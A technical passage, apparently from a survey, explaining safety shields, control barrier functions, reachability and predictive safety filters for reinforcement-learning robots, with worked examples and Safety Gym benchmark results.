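| Cell | Left | Stay | Right | Actions that survive |
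|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 or 3 | 5 or 4 | 5 or 4 | left, stay, right |
| 4 | 3 or 2 | 4 or 3 | 5 or 4 | left, stay, right |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | 3 or 2 | 4 or 3 | stay, right |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | 2 or 1 | 3 or 2 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | none |

The algorithm begins with cells 1 to 5. In the first pass it removes cell 1, where every action can end at the cliff. In the second pass it checks the remaining cells against the smaller set {2, 3, 4, 5}. It keeps cell 2 because going right leads to 3 or 2. It also keeps cells 3, 4 and 5, so the set no longer changes. The shield then permits an action only if all its outcomes lie in this set. It therefore forbids staying in cell 2, although the robot can't fall off the cliff in that step.

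The algorithm removes cell 1 because the model allows for wind, however rare gusts are. If the wind never blows, a robot in that cell can stand on the ice forever, whereas a robot 2 m from the crate and moving at 3 m/s is certain to crash.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. Correctness means that some action is always available and that the rule is never broken, as long as the environment conforms to the abstraction. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far, allowing it would leave a non-zero chance of violation whatever the policy did afterwards. The real environment may be more benign, so such a shield can still block harmless actions.

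### Before or after the agent's choice

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, acts before the agent chooses and gives it a list of permitted actions, which is known as masking. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list, though several common ones have versions that do. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, acts after the agent chooses, replacing an unsafe action and passing on a safe one unchanged. It can protect a finished policy that wasn't designed to work with a shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues consider its big advantage. They also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one.

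Replacing actions complicates learning. Suppose the robot in cell 2 proposes going left and the shield makes it go right. If the algorithm credits the resulting reward to "left", the policy learns that going left from cell 2 works well. The algorithm can instead punish the blocked action, but the final policy may still propose it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield must stay in place after training. Koenighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action the robot took.

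The convergence proofs of ordinary RL still apply with either placement. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs converges on this one too. The argument requires that the shield's corrections don't change over time and that the policy can observe the shield's memory, such as the seconds since the valve last moved. Experiments are needed to determine which placement trains better in practice.

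### When every action carries some risk

If the wind on the track can push the robot two cells instead of one, moving right no longer guarantees progress in that direction. The algorithm removes cell 1, then 2, then 3, then 4 and 5 together, leaving no safe set. No shield with a categorical guarantee therefore exists for this track, even if such gusts are extremely rare.

Probabilistic shields use the likelihood of each outcome. Koenighofer and colleagues call an action safe if the lowest achievable probability of failure within h steps after it is at most a threshold ε. They limit the horizon because a small risk that never goes away eventually leads to failure. On the icy cell with a 10% chance of wind per step, the chance of falling is 65% within ten steps and approaches 100% over time, even under the best policy.

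Like any per-step limit, a threshold applied afresh at every step doesn't bound the total risk. A risk of 1% per step comes to about 63% over 100 steps. On the track with one-cell gusts, let ε be 10% and h be ten steps. Staying in cell 2 leads to the ice with probability 0.1, and the chance of falling in the nine steps after that is 61%. The risk of staying is therefore 6.1%, so the shield permits it at every step. If the wind pushes the robot onto the ice, no action there meets the threshold. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) then allows the least unsafe actions, which here are staying and going right. A robot that always stays put falls if the wind blows at least twice in ten steps, which has a probability of 26%, compared with the shield's threshold of 10%.

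Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge and accept this weakness because they want a shield to permit any action after which the specification can still be met. An engineer could instead divide a total allowed increase of 1 percentage point in the achievable risk evenly among 100 actions, so that each could add at most 0.01 points. But the robot could then never take an action that added half a point, even where it mattered most.

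### Carrying the remaining risk in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide where to spend the risk. They add to each state a "safety level" q, the largest probability of failure still allowed from there on. The level starts at the limit p for the whole run. With every action, the agent must also assign a level to each state that might follow, under two conditions:

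- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current level.
- No level is lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state.

Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B. In each room, one action is safe and the other leads to certain failure. Before the toss, the agent may assign level 1 to room A and level 0 to room B, which lets it take either action in room A but only the safe one in room B. It may also reverse these levels or assign 0.5 to both rooms, but it may not assign 1 to both, because the average would be 1, which exceeds the limit.

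Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in this enlarged problem fails with total probability at most p. A failed state has a risk of 1, so its level must be 1. The expected level starts at p and cannot rise, so the robot can't reach a failed state with a probability greater than p. These levels resemble the Lyapunov allowances of Chow and colleagues, except that the agent can move allowance from one possible future to another.

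They also prove that the restriction does not reduce the achievable reward. If the smallest achievable risks are known exactly, the best policy in the enlarged problem is the best of all policies that respect the limit. In practice an algorithm approximates these risks, and it must not underestimate them. Ordinary value iteration starts from zero and approaches them from below, which would make states look safer than they are, so they use a variant that gives upper bounds.

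The limit applies to each run, both during and after training. The method requires the probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions, and the larger state and action spaces can slow learning. The largest test was a version of Pacman with a 1% limit on the probability of being caught within 1,000 steps. Its safety model had more than 100,000 states, and the shielded agent kept to the limit throughout training.

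### What no probabilistic shield can do

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, asked whether a conventional shield could achieve the same without the agent's declared levels. They define a shield as a rule that takes the history of the current run and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice to execute. Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and leave already safe policies unchanged. The classical shield does both when the failure limit is zero, but Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can do both.

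The two-room example proves this. With a limit of 50%, a policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is safe, whichever room it is, so the shield must permit the action in each room. But a shield that permits it in both rooms also permits the policy that takes it in both, which is certain to fail. When the robot is in room A, the shield has no information about what it would have done in room B. The safety levels of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem because the agent commits itself for both rooms before the toss.

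Conventional shields therefore have to give up either some permissiveness or the guarantee of safety. Heck and colleagues describe a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about the branches it can't observe, and an optimistic one, which assumes the best. The pessimistic shield is always safe, but in their tests it permitted no more than the classical shield. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit.

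The paper places "saturated" shields between the two. These are safe and can't permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the two-room example, one such shield permits the fatal action only in A and another only in B. Saturated shields always exist, but the paper gives no algorithm that produces one directly. Its method approaches one step by step. It starts from the classical shield and adds a recorded choice, with the history that led to it, whenever the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit still meets the limit.

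These additions can also be made while the system operates, but only between runs. If the shield were updated during a run, it could allow the fatal action in whichever room the robot had entered, and the total risk would again be 100%.

In a simulated drone delivery task with a 20% limit on the risk of failure, an agent that ignored safety failed with probability 24%. The classical shield reduced this to zero but permitted only 21% of the agent's choices. A common heuristic shield, which compares each action with the safest one available, permitted every choice and left the risk at 24%. The shield built from recorded choices permitted 66% and had a risk of exactly 20%. For an agent that acted at random in the same task, however, this shield was no more permissive than the classical one, perhaps because random behaviour seldom repeats a history.

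All these calculations assume known transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead lets the probabilities vary within a given set. Its shield must leave at least one permitted choice after every transition that the set allows.

### One proof for a family of models

An engineer who doesn't know how well a robot's brakes work has to design the shield for the worst case, which makes the robot move slowly even on a dry floor. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove safety once for a whole family of models and narrow the family down during operation. They use differential dynamic logic, in which a proof can treat speeds and distances as symbols standing for any real number, instead of enumerating states.

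Their running example is a train at position x with speed v that must stop before point e. It can brake at B or accelerate at A, and it makes a new decision at least every T seconds. The shield permits acceleration only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The first three terms give the position after T seconds of acceleration, and the last is the distance needed to stop from the new speed. The proof covers all positive values of A, B and T.

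Feng and colleagues then suppose that a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max, full braking at a nominal rate B produces a deceleration of at least θ_min·B − φ_max. The shield's formula contains these bounds as symbols, so changing their values requires no new proof. For example, if B is 2 m/s², θ_min is 0.6 and φ_max is 0.2 m/s², a robot is guaranteed to brake at 1 m/s² or more and needs at most 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05 m/s², the guaranteed rate rises to 1.75 m/s² and the distance falls to about 2.6 m.

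For each such shield, the designer must prove that a condition (here, that the train can still stop in time) implies safety, that the condition still holds after every permitted action, and that at least one action is always permitted. Better bounds must never make a safe state unsafe. Software can complete these proofs automatically for simple equations of motion, but harder equations may need human guidance.

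Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic. The designer sets a tolerated chance of failure, for example one in a million, and each statistical update uses up part of it. When too little is left, the updates stop. The rule that selects measurements must not depend on their values, because an agent that kept only the most favourable readings could wrongly conclude that an unsafe speed is safe.

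The example treats θ and φ as constants, so measurements on a dry floor would give false confidence if the floor later became wet. A variant for a track of unknown slope avoids the same mistake across positions by loosening each bound as the train moves away from where the measurement was made. This requires a known limit on how quickly the effect of the slope can change.

### Correct abstractions and exponential growth

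Every proof in this section depends on the abstraction. If the wind can in fact push the robot two cells, the shield in the table still lets the robot stay in cell 3, where one gust can push it onto the ice. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the system, because the system only has to succeed in environments that fit the model. After such behaviour, their shield permits every action. Koenighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep the system out of any state marked "collision", but can't ensure that a camera recognises the obstacle.

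The other drawback is computation. Solving the game takes time proportional to its size, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. One robot on the six-cell track has 6 positions, and ten robots have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, joint positions. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, and that real applications may need far more.

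A shield's model can be much smaller than the full model if it leaves out whatever doesn't affect safety. In Pacman, each coin is either present or eaten, so every coin doubles the number of states in the full game, but the shield's model can omit the coins. When a person is nearby, the model has to include their position and speed because these affect safety.

For a machine that moves continuously, engineers also have to divide distances and speeds into cells, and the shield must treat every point in a cell as if it were the worst one. If all distances from 2 to 3 m from the crate share a cell, the shield treats a robot at 2.4 m and 3 m/s as if it were at 2 m, where it couldn't stop in time, even though it can stop from 2.4 m. Smaller cells reduce this error, but with six variables, halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of states by 64.

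## Proofs about safety filters for continuous motion

When engineers have equations for a machine's motion, a formula can replace the table of cells. A control barrier function (CBF) gives each state x a number h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A safety filter then limits how fast this number may fall. For the warehouse robot, h is the distance to the crate in metres.

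Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. If the boundary is smooth, a system that starts in the set stays there if and only if h never decreases at the boundary. Some earlier definitions for controlled systems required that h never decrease anywhere, but under that rule the robot could never move closer to the crate. The modern condition is milder:

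ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant, measured per second. (The general theory replaces αh by any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.) The function h is a CBF if every state has at least one available action that meets this condition.

The proof that h stays non-negative is short. Multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which is never negative while the condition holds. The product therefore never falls below its starting value h(0), which means that

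h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

If the robot starts inside the safe set, the right-hand side is always positive, and so is h. Starting from 1 m with α = 1, the robot is still at least 37 cm away after one second and 5 cm after three.

The inequality also forces a robot that starts outside the safe set back toward it. If a bump has pushed the robot to h = −0.5 m, h must be at least −0.18 m one second later. Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice because noise and modelling errors can push a real system over the boundary. They also cite a converse for safe sets that are bounded and smooth-edged. If some controller can keep the system in such a set, then h meets the condition for a suitable choice of the function that replaces αh, so requiring a CBF is no stricter than requiring safety.

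### The smallest correction

For many machines, the action u enters the equations of motion linearly, so that

ḣ = p(x) + q(x)·u.

Here p is the rate at which h changes when the action is zero, and the vector q gives the effect of each component of the action. The CBF condition then becomes p + q·u ≥ −αh, which permits all actions on one side of a straight line or plane. The filter picks the permitted action nearest to the nominal action u₀:

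minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to p + q·u ≥ −αh.

This is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve in real time. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the approach from older barrier functions, which could verify a finished system but not directly produce a controller.

With a single constraint, the solution is a formula. Let η = p + q·u₀ + αh, which is negative when the nominal action breaks the condition. If η ≥ 0, the filter leaves u₀ alone. Otherwise, the shortest way to the permitted side runs at right angles to its edge, along q, and the result is

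u = u₀ − ηq/‖q‖².

Substituting this into the condition gives p + q·u + αh = η − η = 0, so the corrected action satisfies it with equality.

Suppose the robot can change speed instantly, it is 1 m from the crate with α = 1, and the nominal policy commands an approach at 1.5 m/s. The distance falls at the approach speed, so p = 0 and q = −1, and η = −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. The filter therefore reduces the speed to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 m/s. At 0.5 m from the crate, the filtered speed would be 0.5 m/s. The filter first intervenes at 1.5 m, or at 0.5 m if α = 3. Because q has no sideways component, the filter never changes the robot's sideways speed, and the robot can still steer around the crate as it slows down.

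A second obstacle adds one inequality to the program. Suppose a pallet stands 0.4 m to the robot's left, and the nominal velocity is 1.5 m/s forwards and 0.6 m/s to the left. The crate's inequality limits the forward speed to 1.0 m/s and the pallet's limits the leftward speed to 0.4 m/s, so the filter outputs these two values. The filter needs the pallet's position but no training. A policy trained under a cost budget would need further runs to learn about a new kind of obstacle.

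With several inequalities, the one-line formula no longer applies in general. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, avoid this by merging M barrier functions into one:

h̃ = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M)).

This h̃ never exceeds the smallest of the original functions and is at most (ln M)/β below it. For two obstacles and β = 10 per metre, the merged safe set is up to 7 cm tighter than the true one.

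### Computing the largest safe set

The CBF theorem requires a valid h. According to *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024), the method's main limitations include that h is hard to construct and that designers don't know the largest safe set in advance. Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes that set.

The method starts from a function l(x), usually the distance to the failure set, with a negative sign inside it. The value V(x) is the smallest l that the system will encounter from state x if it is controlled as well as possible:

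V(x) = max over all control signals of (min over all future times of l).

When the braking robot from the stopping-distance example is 2.4 m from the crate and moving at 3 m/s, it can stop 15 cm short of the crate, so V = 0.15. At 2 m and the same speed, V is negative. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set, because from any other state every control signal ends in failure.

To compute V, engineers lay a grid over the states and set V = l at every point. They then update each point repeatedly by the rule

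V_new(x) = min(l(x), max over actions of V_old(x′)),

where x′ is the state that the action leads to after a short time. The values settle when a longer look ahead no longer changes the outcome. This resembles the fixed-point algorithm for shields, but each point stores a margin instead of a yes or no. (In continuous time, the rule becomes the partial differential equation that gives the method its name.) *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) traces the theory to differential games, in which a disturbance such as wind acts as an opponent. The calculation then assumes the worst disturbance within a stated bound.

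During operation, the filter looks up V and, if V is close to zero, replaces the nominal action with the one that increases V fastest. Wang and colleagues describe this as the least restrictive intervention in principle, but warn that the control can chatter, switching rapidly back and forth, when the nominal policy keeps driving towards the boundary. A CBF's quadratic program instead slows the approach to the boundary gradually.

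The grid limits HJ reachability to small systems. With 100 points per quantity and 4 bytes per point, a grid over five quantities takes 40 gigabytes of memory, and one over six takes 4 terabytes. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) calls grid methods practically intractable beyond five dimensions, and Wang and colleagues put the limit at about six. Their simplified car has five dimensions, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Engineers can handle larger systems by splitting the system into parts or using a reduced-order model, both of which take extra design work, or by training a neural network to approximate V.

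### Planning an escape at every step

Predictive filters don't need a safe set for the whole state space. Whenever the nominal policy proposes an action, they check whether the robot could still escape afterwards. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, require a small "terminal" safe set in which a known controller can keep the system safe for ever. For the warehouse robot, this could be the set of states in which it stands still, clear of the crate. At every step, their filter searches for N actions that satisfy two conditions:

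- All predicted states and actions stay within the limits.
- The predicted state after N steps lies in the terminal set.

Among such plans, it chooses one whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action. It executes only that action and then plans again.

Safety follows by induction if the model is exact. After the robot executes the first action of a valid N-step plan, the remaining N − 1 actions still lead to the terminal set. The search for a new N-step plan may fail, since Wabersich and Zeilinger allow very general terminal sets. If it does, the filter repeats the search with a shorter horizon that ends when the old plan would have ended. The rest of the old plan solves this shorter problem, so a solution always exists. When that plan runs out, the terminal controller takes over.

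The robot is again at 2.4 m and 3 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s and N = 20. The nominal policy would hold this speed, but no valid plan starts with that action. A valid plan exists if the robot brakes at about 1 m/s² now and at the full 2 m/s² from the next step on, so the filter brakes at about 1 m/s². With a shorter horizon of N = 10, every plan has to end at rest within one second, so the filter would keep the robot below about 2 m/s even in an empty hall.

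Model predictive shielding is simpler and uses a fixed fallback controller, such as full braking. A state is recoverable if, in simulation, this controller brings the robot to a safe resting state within N steps. As Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts for one step. The robot therefore moves only between recoverable states. This argument requires a simulator that predicts each outcome correctly, and Banerjee and colleagues assume deterministic motion.

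The fallback controller ignores the task. A robot that meets an obstacle may stop in front of it, even if it could safely have driven around. Banerjee and colleagues measure this loss as "recovery regret", the expected difference between the best achievable return and the return after the fallback action. Their dynamic filter replaces the fallback action with the start of a short plan through recoverable states, chosen for its reward. The policy's estimate of future reward accounts for what happens after the plan ends. They prove a bound on the regret that shrinks exponentially as the plan gets longer, although the computation needed for planning also grows exponentially. In simulations on 13 tasks, the dynamic filter intervened 76% less often than the ordinary one and earned 29% more reward.

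The methods divide the work differently between design and operation.

| Filter | Computed in advance | Computed at every step | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | A formula for h, and a proof that some action always meets the condition | One formula, or a small quadratic program | Finding h |
| HJ reachability | V at every grid point | A table lookup, and the best safe action near the boundary | Memory beyond five or six dimensions |
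| Predictive filter | A terminal safe set and its controller | A search over N future actions | Solving the search in time |
| Model predictive shielding | A fallback controller | One simulation of N steps | A fallback that ignores the task |

A CBF filter needs the least computation of these methods, so it suits a robot that makes hundreds of decisions per second. Predictive methods are attractive when the equations are known but too complicated to derive a good h from.

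### Brakes and other limits

The earlier example assumed that the robot could choose its speed freely. A real robot controls how hard it brakes or accelerates, so distance alone is not a valid barrier. The distance d changes at a rate of −v, regardless of the braking at that instant. At 2 m and 3 m/s with α = 1, the condition becomes −3 ≥ −2, which is false for every action. With a larger α, the condition still fails, but closer to the crate.

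Ames and colleagues describe two remedies. The first, an exponential CBF, applies the condition to a new quantity that includes the speed, such as kd − v for the robot, where k is a constant. As long as kd − v ≥ 0, the distance falls no faster than kd, so it stays positive by the proof above. The rate of change of kd − v does depend on the brakes. At the boundary, where v = kd, the robot has to brake at a rate of at least kv. If it travels at up to 3 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², k can't exceed 2/3.

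The robot must then keep 4.5 m away at 3 m/s, twice its true stopping distance, and 1.5 m away at 1 m/s, six times the true distance. This rule is a fixed time gap of 1.5 seconds, which is simple but wastes space at low speeds. Ames and colleagues use a time gap of this kind in a barrier for adaptive cruise control.

The other remedy builds h from an evading manoeuvre. The designer picks a manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h(x) as the smallest distance to the obstacle that would occur if the robot carried it out from x onwards. For the braking robot,

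h = d − v²/4.

Ames and colleagues cite a theorem that, under mild technical conditions, such an h is a CBF and the manoeuvre itself always meets the condition. The filter therefore never requires more braking than the robot can produce. In this example, computing ḣ gives a minimum braking rate of 2(1 − αh/v), which never exceeds 2 m/s² in the safe set. A robot moving at 3 m/s must start braking 5.25 m from the crate if α = 1, but can wait until it is 2.55 m away if α = 10.

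For complicated machines, there may be no such formula. Simulating the manoeuvre gives a value for h, but the quadratic program also needs its gradient, which takes much more computation to estimate as the number of state quantities grows. If the equations consist of polynomials, software can search for a polynomial h instead. A sum of squares can't be negative, so if the software can write each expression that must be nonnegative as a sum of squares, the required inequalities hold in every state. Researchers have found barriers for lane keeping and cruise control this way, although the resulting safe set may be smaller than necessary.

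### Constraints that conflict

Two valid barriers can demand incompatible actions. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s in an aisle too narrow to pass, and a crate stands behind the robot. Let h₁ be the distance to the person, h₂ the distance to the crate and r the speed at which the robot backs away. With α = 1, the two conditions are

r ≥ 1 − h₁ and r ≤ h₂.

A robot that can choose its speed freely can always meet either condition alone, but it can meet both only if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1. Once the free space in the aisle shrinks below 1 m, the quadratic program has no solution, and the theory doesn't cover what the robot should do.

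Designers can add a slack variable that lets the program violate a constraint in exchange for a large penalty. Ames and colleagues do this for the constraint that drives the system towards its goal, so that safety takes priority over progress. Slack on a safety constraint would also ensure that the program always has a solution, but it would remove the safety guarantee.

HJ reachability and predictive filters account for all constraints together, so they detect such conflicts before the robot is trapped. An engineer includes both obstacles by setting l to the smaller of the two distances. If the person may keep walking, V is negative everywhere in the aisle, so the safe set is empty, as in the earlier pedestrian example.

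### Time between decisions

The proof assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, but a computer holds each action for a time Δt before choosing the next. If the robot moves at the highest permitted speed, αh, during that time, its distance shrinks from h to (1 − αΔt)h. With α = 1 and Δt = 0.1 s, the distance shrinks by a tenth per step and never reaches zero. With α = 12 and the same Δt, the filter would allow 12 m/s at a distance of 1 m, and the robot would cover 1.2 m before the next correction. Therefore, αΔt must not exceed 1.

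Curved boundaries add another error, because the robot moves in a straight line between decisions. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, bound this error for a robot whose action is its velocity. After k steps,

h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h₀ − μ/(αΔt),

where μ is the largest error from curvature in a single step. Suppose the robot has to stay inside a circle with a radius of 1 m and moves along the edge at 1 m/s. With Δt = 0.1 s, each straight step takes it about 5 mm outwards, and for α = 1 the bound allows h to fall to −5 cm. With Δt = 0.01 s, this shrinks to −5 mm. A designer can add that amount to the safety margin. The result applies at the moments of decision, so the motion between them needs a separate check.

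### A wrong model

Suppose a slope that the model omits makes the robot drift towards the crate at 0.3 m/s. The nominal policy keeps pushing forwards, and the filter allows a speed of αh. The true rate of change is then

ḣ = −αh − 0.3,

and h settles where this is zero, at −0.3/α. With α = 1 this is −0.3 m. At that point the filter commands a retreat at 0.3 m/s, which exactly cancels the drift. If h were the bare distance, the robot would hit the crate. If the designer had subtracted a margin of half a metre from it, the robot would come to rest 20 cm away.

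The guarantee thus weakens gradually when the error is a bounded drift. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves the general result that the system stays in a set somewhat larger than the intended one. A larger α reduces the overshoot, to −0.1 m for α = 3, but also permits a faster approach and requires more frequent decisions.

If the designer knows a bound on the drift, the filter can allow for it in advance. With a bound of 0.3 m/s, the robust condition requires that the modelled rate satisfy

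ḣ ≥ −αh + 0.3.

The true rate is at most 0.3 lower, so it satisfies the original condition and h stays non-negative. The filter is more cautious as a result. At 1 m, the robot may approach at 0.7 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s. On a level floor, where there is no drift, it stops 30 cm short of the boundary, which removes 60 cm of usable width in an aisle with obstacles on both sides. If the true drift is 0.5 m/s, h still ends at −0.2 m. Guerrier and colleagues point to both robust CBFs and adaptive CBFs, which deal with uncertain parameters. As with the adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues, better information about the machine can make the filter less cautious.

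Predictive filters need a similar allowance, because a plan that reaches the terminal set in the model may miss it in reality. Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the predicted path with a tube that widens with each step and contains the true path with a chosen probability. They then tighten the limits on the predicted path so that the whole tube stays within the original limits. Their guarantee covers the probability of staying safe over the entire run.

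If the model error exceeds this allowance, the planning problem may have no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution because it penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them. They prove that its solutions steer the system back towards states in which the original filter works, and demonstrate this in numerical examples. The robot may break limits on the way back, so this recovery mechanism doesn't restore the original guarantee.

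### Getting stuck at the boundary

A safe robot can also fail to reach its goal. Suppose a robot drives straight at a round obstacle with the goal directly behind it. At the obstacle's boundary, the CBF filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle. Here that is the entire velocity, so the robot stops, even though its nominal policy would reach the goal from any starting point if there were no obstacles.

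Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that all such unwanted resting points lie on the boundary of the safe set. If the action is the robot's velocity, they occur exactly where the nominal velocity points straight out of the set. Their positions don't depend on α or on which function h describes the same safe set, so tuning α can't remove them.

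Resting points that are saddle points are harmless in practice, because they attract only trajectories that arrive along an exact line, and the slightest sideways push sends the robot around the obstacle. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) drew attention to stable resting points, which capture every trajectory that comes near them.

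A round obstacle can produce either kind, depending on the nominal controller. Suppose the goal is at the origin, an obstacle with a radius of 1 m is centred at (2, 0), and the nominal velocity is (−k₁x, −k₂y). The point (3, 0), on the far side of the obstacle, is always a resting point. If the robot is slightly to one side of it, the forward command pushes the robot outwards around the obstacle, while the sideways command pulls it back towards the line y = 0. The sideways pull is stronger if k₂ is more than 3 times k₁. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 6, the robot gets stuck at (3, 0) from a wide range of starting points. Two saddle points, at about (2.4, 0.92) and (2.4, −0.92), bound the part of the obstacle's boundary from which the robot slides to (3, 0).

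These numbers agree with a general count by Mestres and colleagues. For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, the number of unwanted resting points is odd, and saddles outnumber stable points by one (assuming every resting point is one or the other). There is always at least one saddle, so the best possible outcome is one saddle and no stable points. If the safe set is bounded, as in a closed room, the number of unwanted resting points is even and half are saddles, so there can be none.

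The filter can also cause motion that never settles. Mestres and colleagues extend the example above to three dimensions, with a spherical obstacle and a nominal motion that also rotates about the line through the goal and the centre of the sphere. With the same gains of 1 and 6, one trajectory circles forever on the far side of the sphere, at a radius of about 0.92 m. This limit cycle is the ring that the two saddle points trace out when they rotate, so it is unstable and a small disturbance would end it. In the plane, a large enough α rules out limit cycles, and every bounded trajectory ends at the goal or at an unwanted resting point. The time between decisions limits how large α can be.

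Keeping a system inside a badly chosen safe set can force its state to grow without bound. Suppose a cart on a line must keep its velocity in m/s at or above its position in metres minus 1. Once past 1 m, it must keep moving outwards, and the further it goes, the faster it must move. Mestres and colleagues show that every linear system with fewer actuators than state variables has a safe set that causes this problem under any controller.

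Chen and colleagues try to remove the stable resting points by tuning the nominal controller and the filter together. They keep h fixed and adjust the gains of a linear nominal controller, the value of α, and the weights that determine which permitted action counts as nearest to the nominal one. Each round of the optimisation simulates the filtered system from 512 starting points. The loss is the squared distance from the goal at the end of the run plus a smaller term for distance along the way, so trajectories that get stuck have a high loss. The gradient of this loss determines the next adjustment.

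In every round, the filter keeps the system in the safe set whatever the parameters are, if the barrier is valid. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the first nominal controller would reach the goal without the filter, so would every later one, because their update rule keeps the gains stabilising. An engineer can therefore stop the optimisation at any time and still have a usable controller.

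They tested the method in simulation on a point in the plane whose velocity can be set freely. Inside a disc, the initial controller had two unwanted resting points, one of them stable. They observed none after the optimisation. With a single round obstacle, the optimisation removed a stable resting point, and the trajectories suggested that one unstable point remained, which is the best possible result. In a walled area with five elliptical obstacles, the initial controller had three stable resting points and one unstable. After the optimisation, all the remaining points were unstable, and every sampled trajectory reached the goal.

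The proof guarantees safety and a stabilising nominal controller, but the evidence that no trap remains comes only from the sampled trajectories. The method also requires linear equations of motion and a linear nominal controller, which excludes neural-network policies. For some obstacles, no tuning of this kind can work. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a non-convex obstacle that has a stable resting point under every stabilising nominal controller. A robot stuck there needs a planner that can temporarily send it away from its goal.

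## Simulation benchmarks of constrained training

Until 2019, papers on constrained training used different simulated tasks and safety measures, so their results were hard to compare. In November of that year, OpenAI released a common set of tasks, called Safety Gym, to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train (OpenAI, *Safety Gym*, 2019). Newer software has since replaced Safety Gym, but researchers still use its tasks, and later tests have largely confirmed its most surprising result.

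### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes three simulated robots. Point has one motor for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with twelve controls. Each robot has three tasks, which are to reach a series of goals, press whichever button is lit, or push a box to a series of goals. The robot must avoid up to five kinds of object: circles on the floor called hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has one version with few of these objects and one with many, which makes 18 environments. Nine more have no constraints. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a route.

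Every step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, regardless of the object involved. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the cost budget in the experiments was 25. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo trained for 100 million steps. Ray and colleagues trained every method three times in each environment, using a different random seed each time.

They recorded the average reward and cost per episode, and the "cost rate", which is the total cost since the start of training divided by the number of steps. A cost rate of 0.025 means the average training episode just met the budget.

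The experiments compared Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) with two standard RL algorithms that ignore costs, TRPO and PPO, and with Lagrangian versions of both. The table gives averages over the 18 environments at the end of training, scaled so that PPO scores 1. Excess cost is the part of the final policy's cost above the budget.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost of final policy | Cost rate over training |
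|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO kept 78% of PPO's reward but also 59% of its excess cost. At that ratio, a PPO cost of 65 would correspond to a CPO cost of about 49, nearly twice the budget. The Lagrangian methods removed more than 97% of the excess cost but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the reward.

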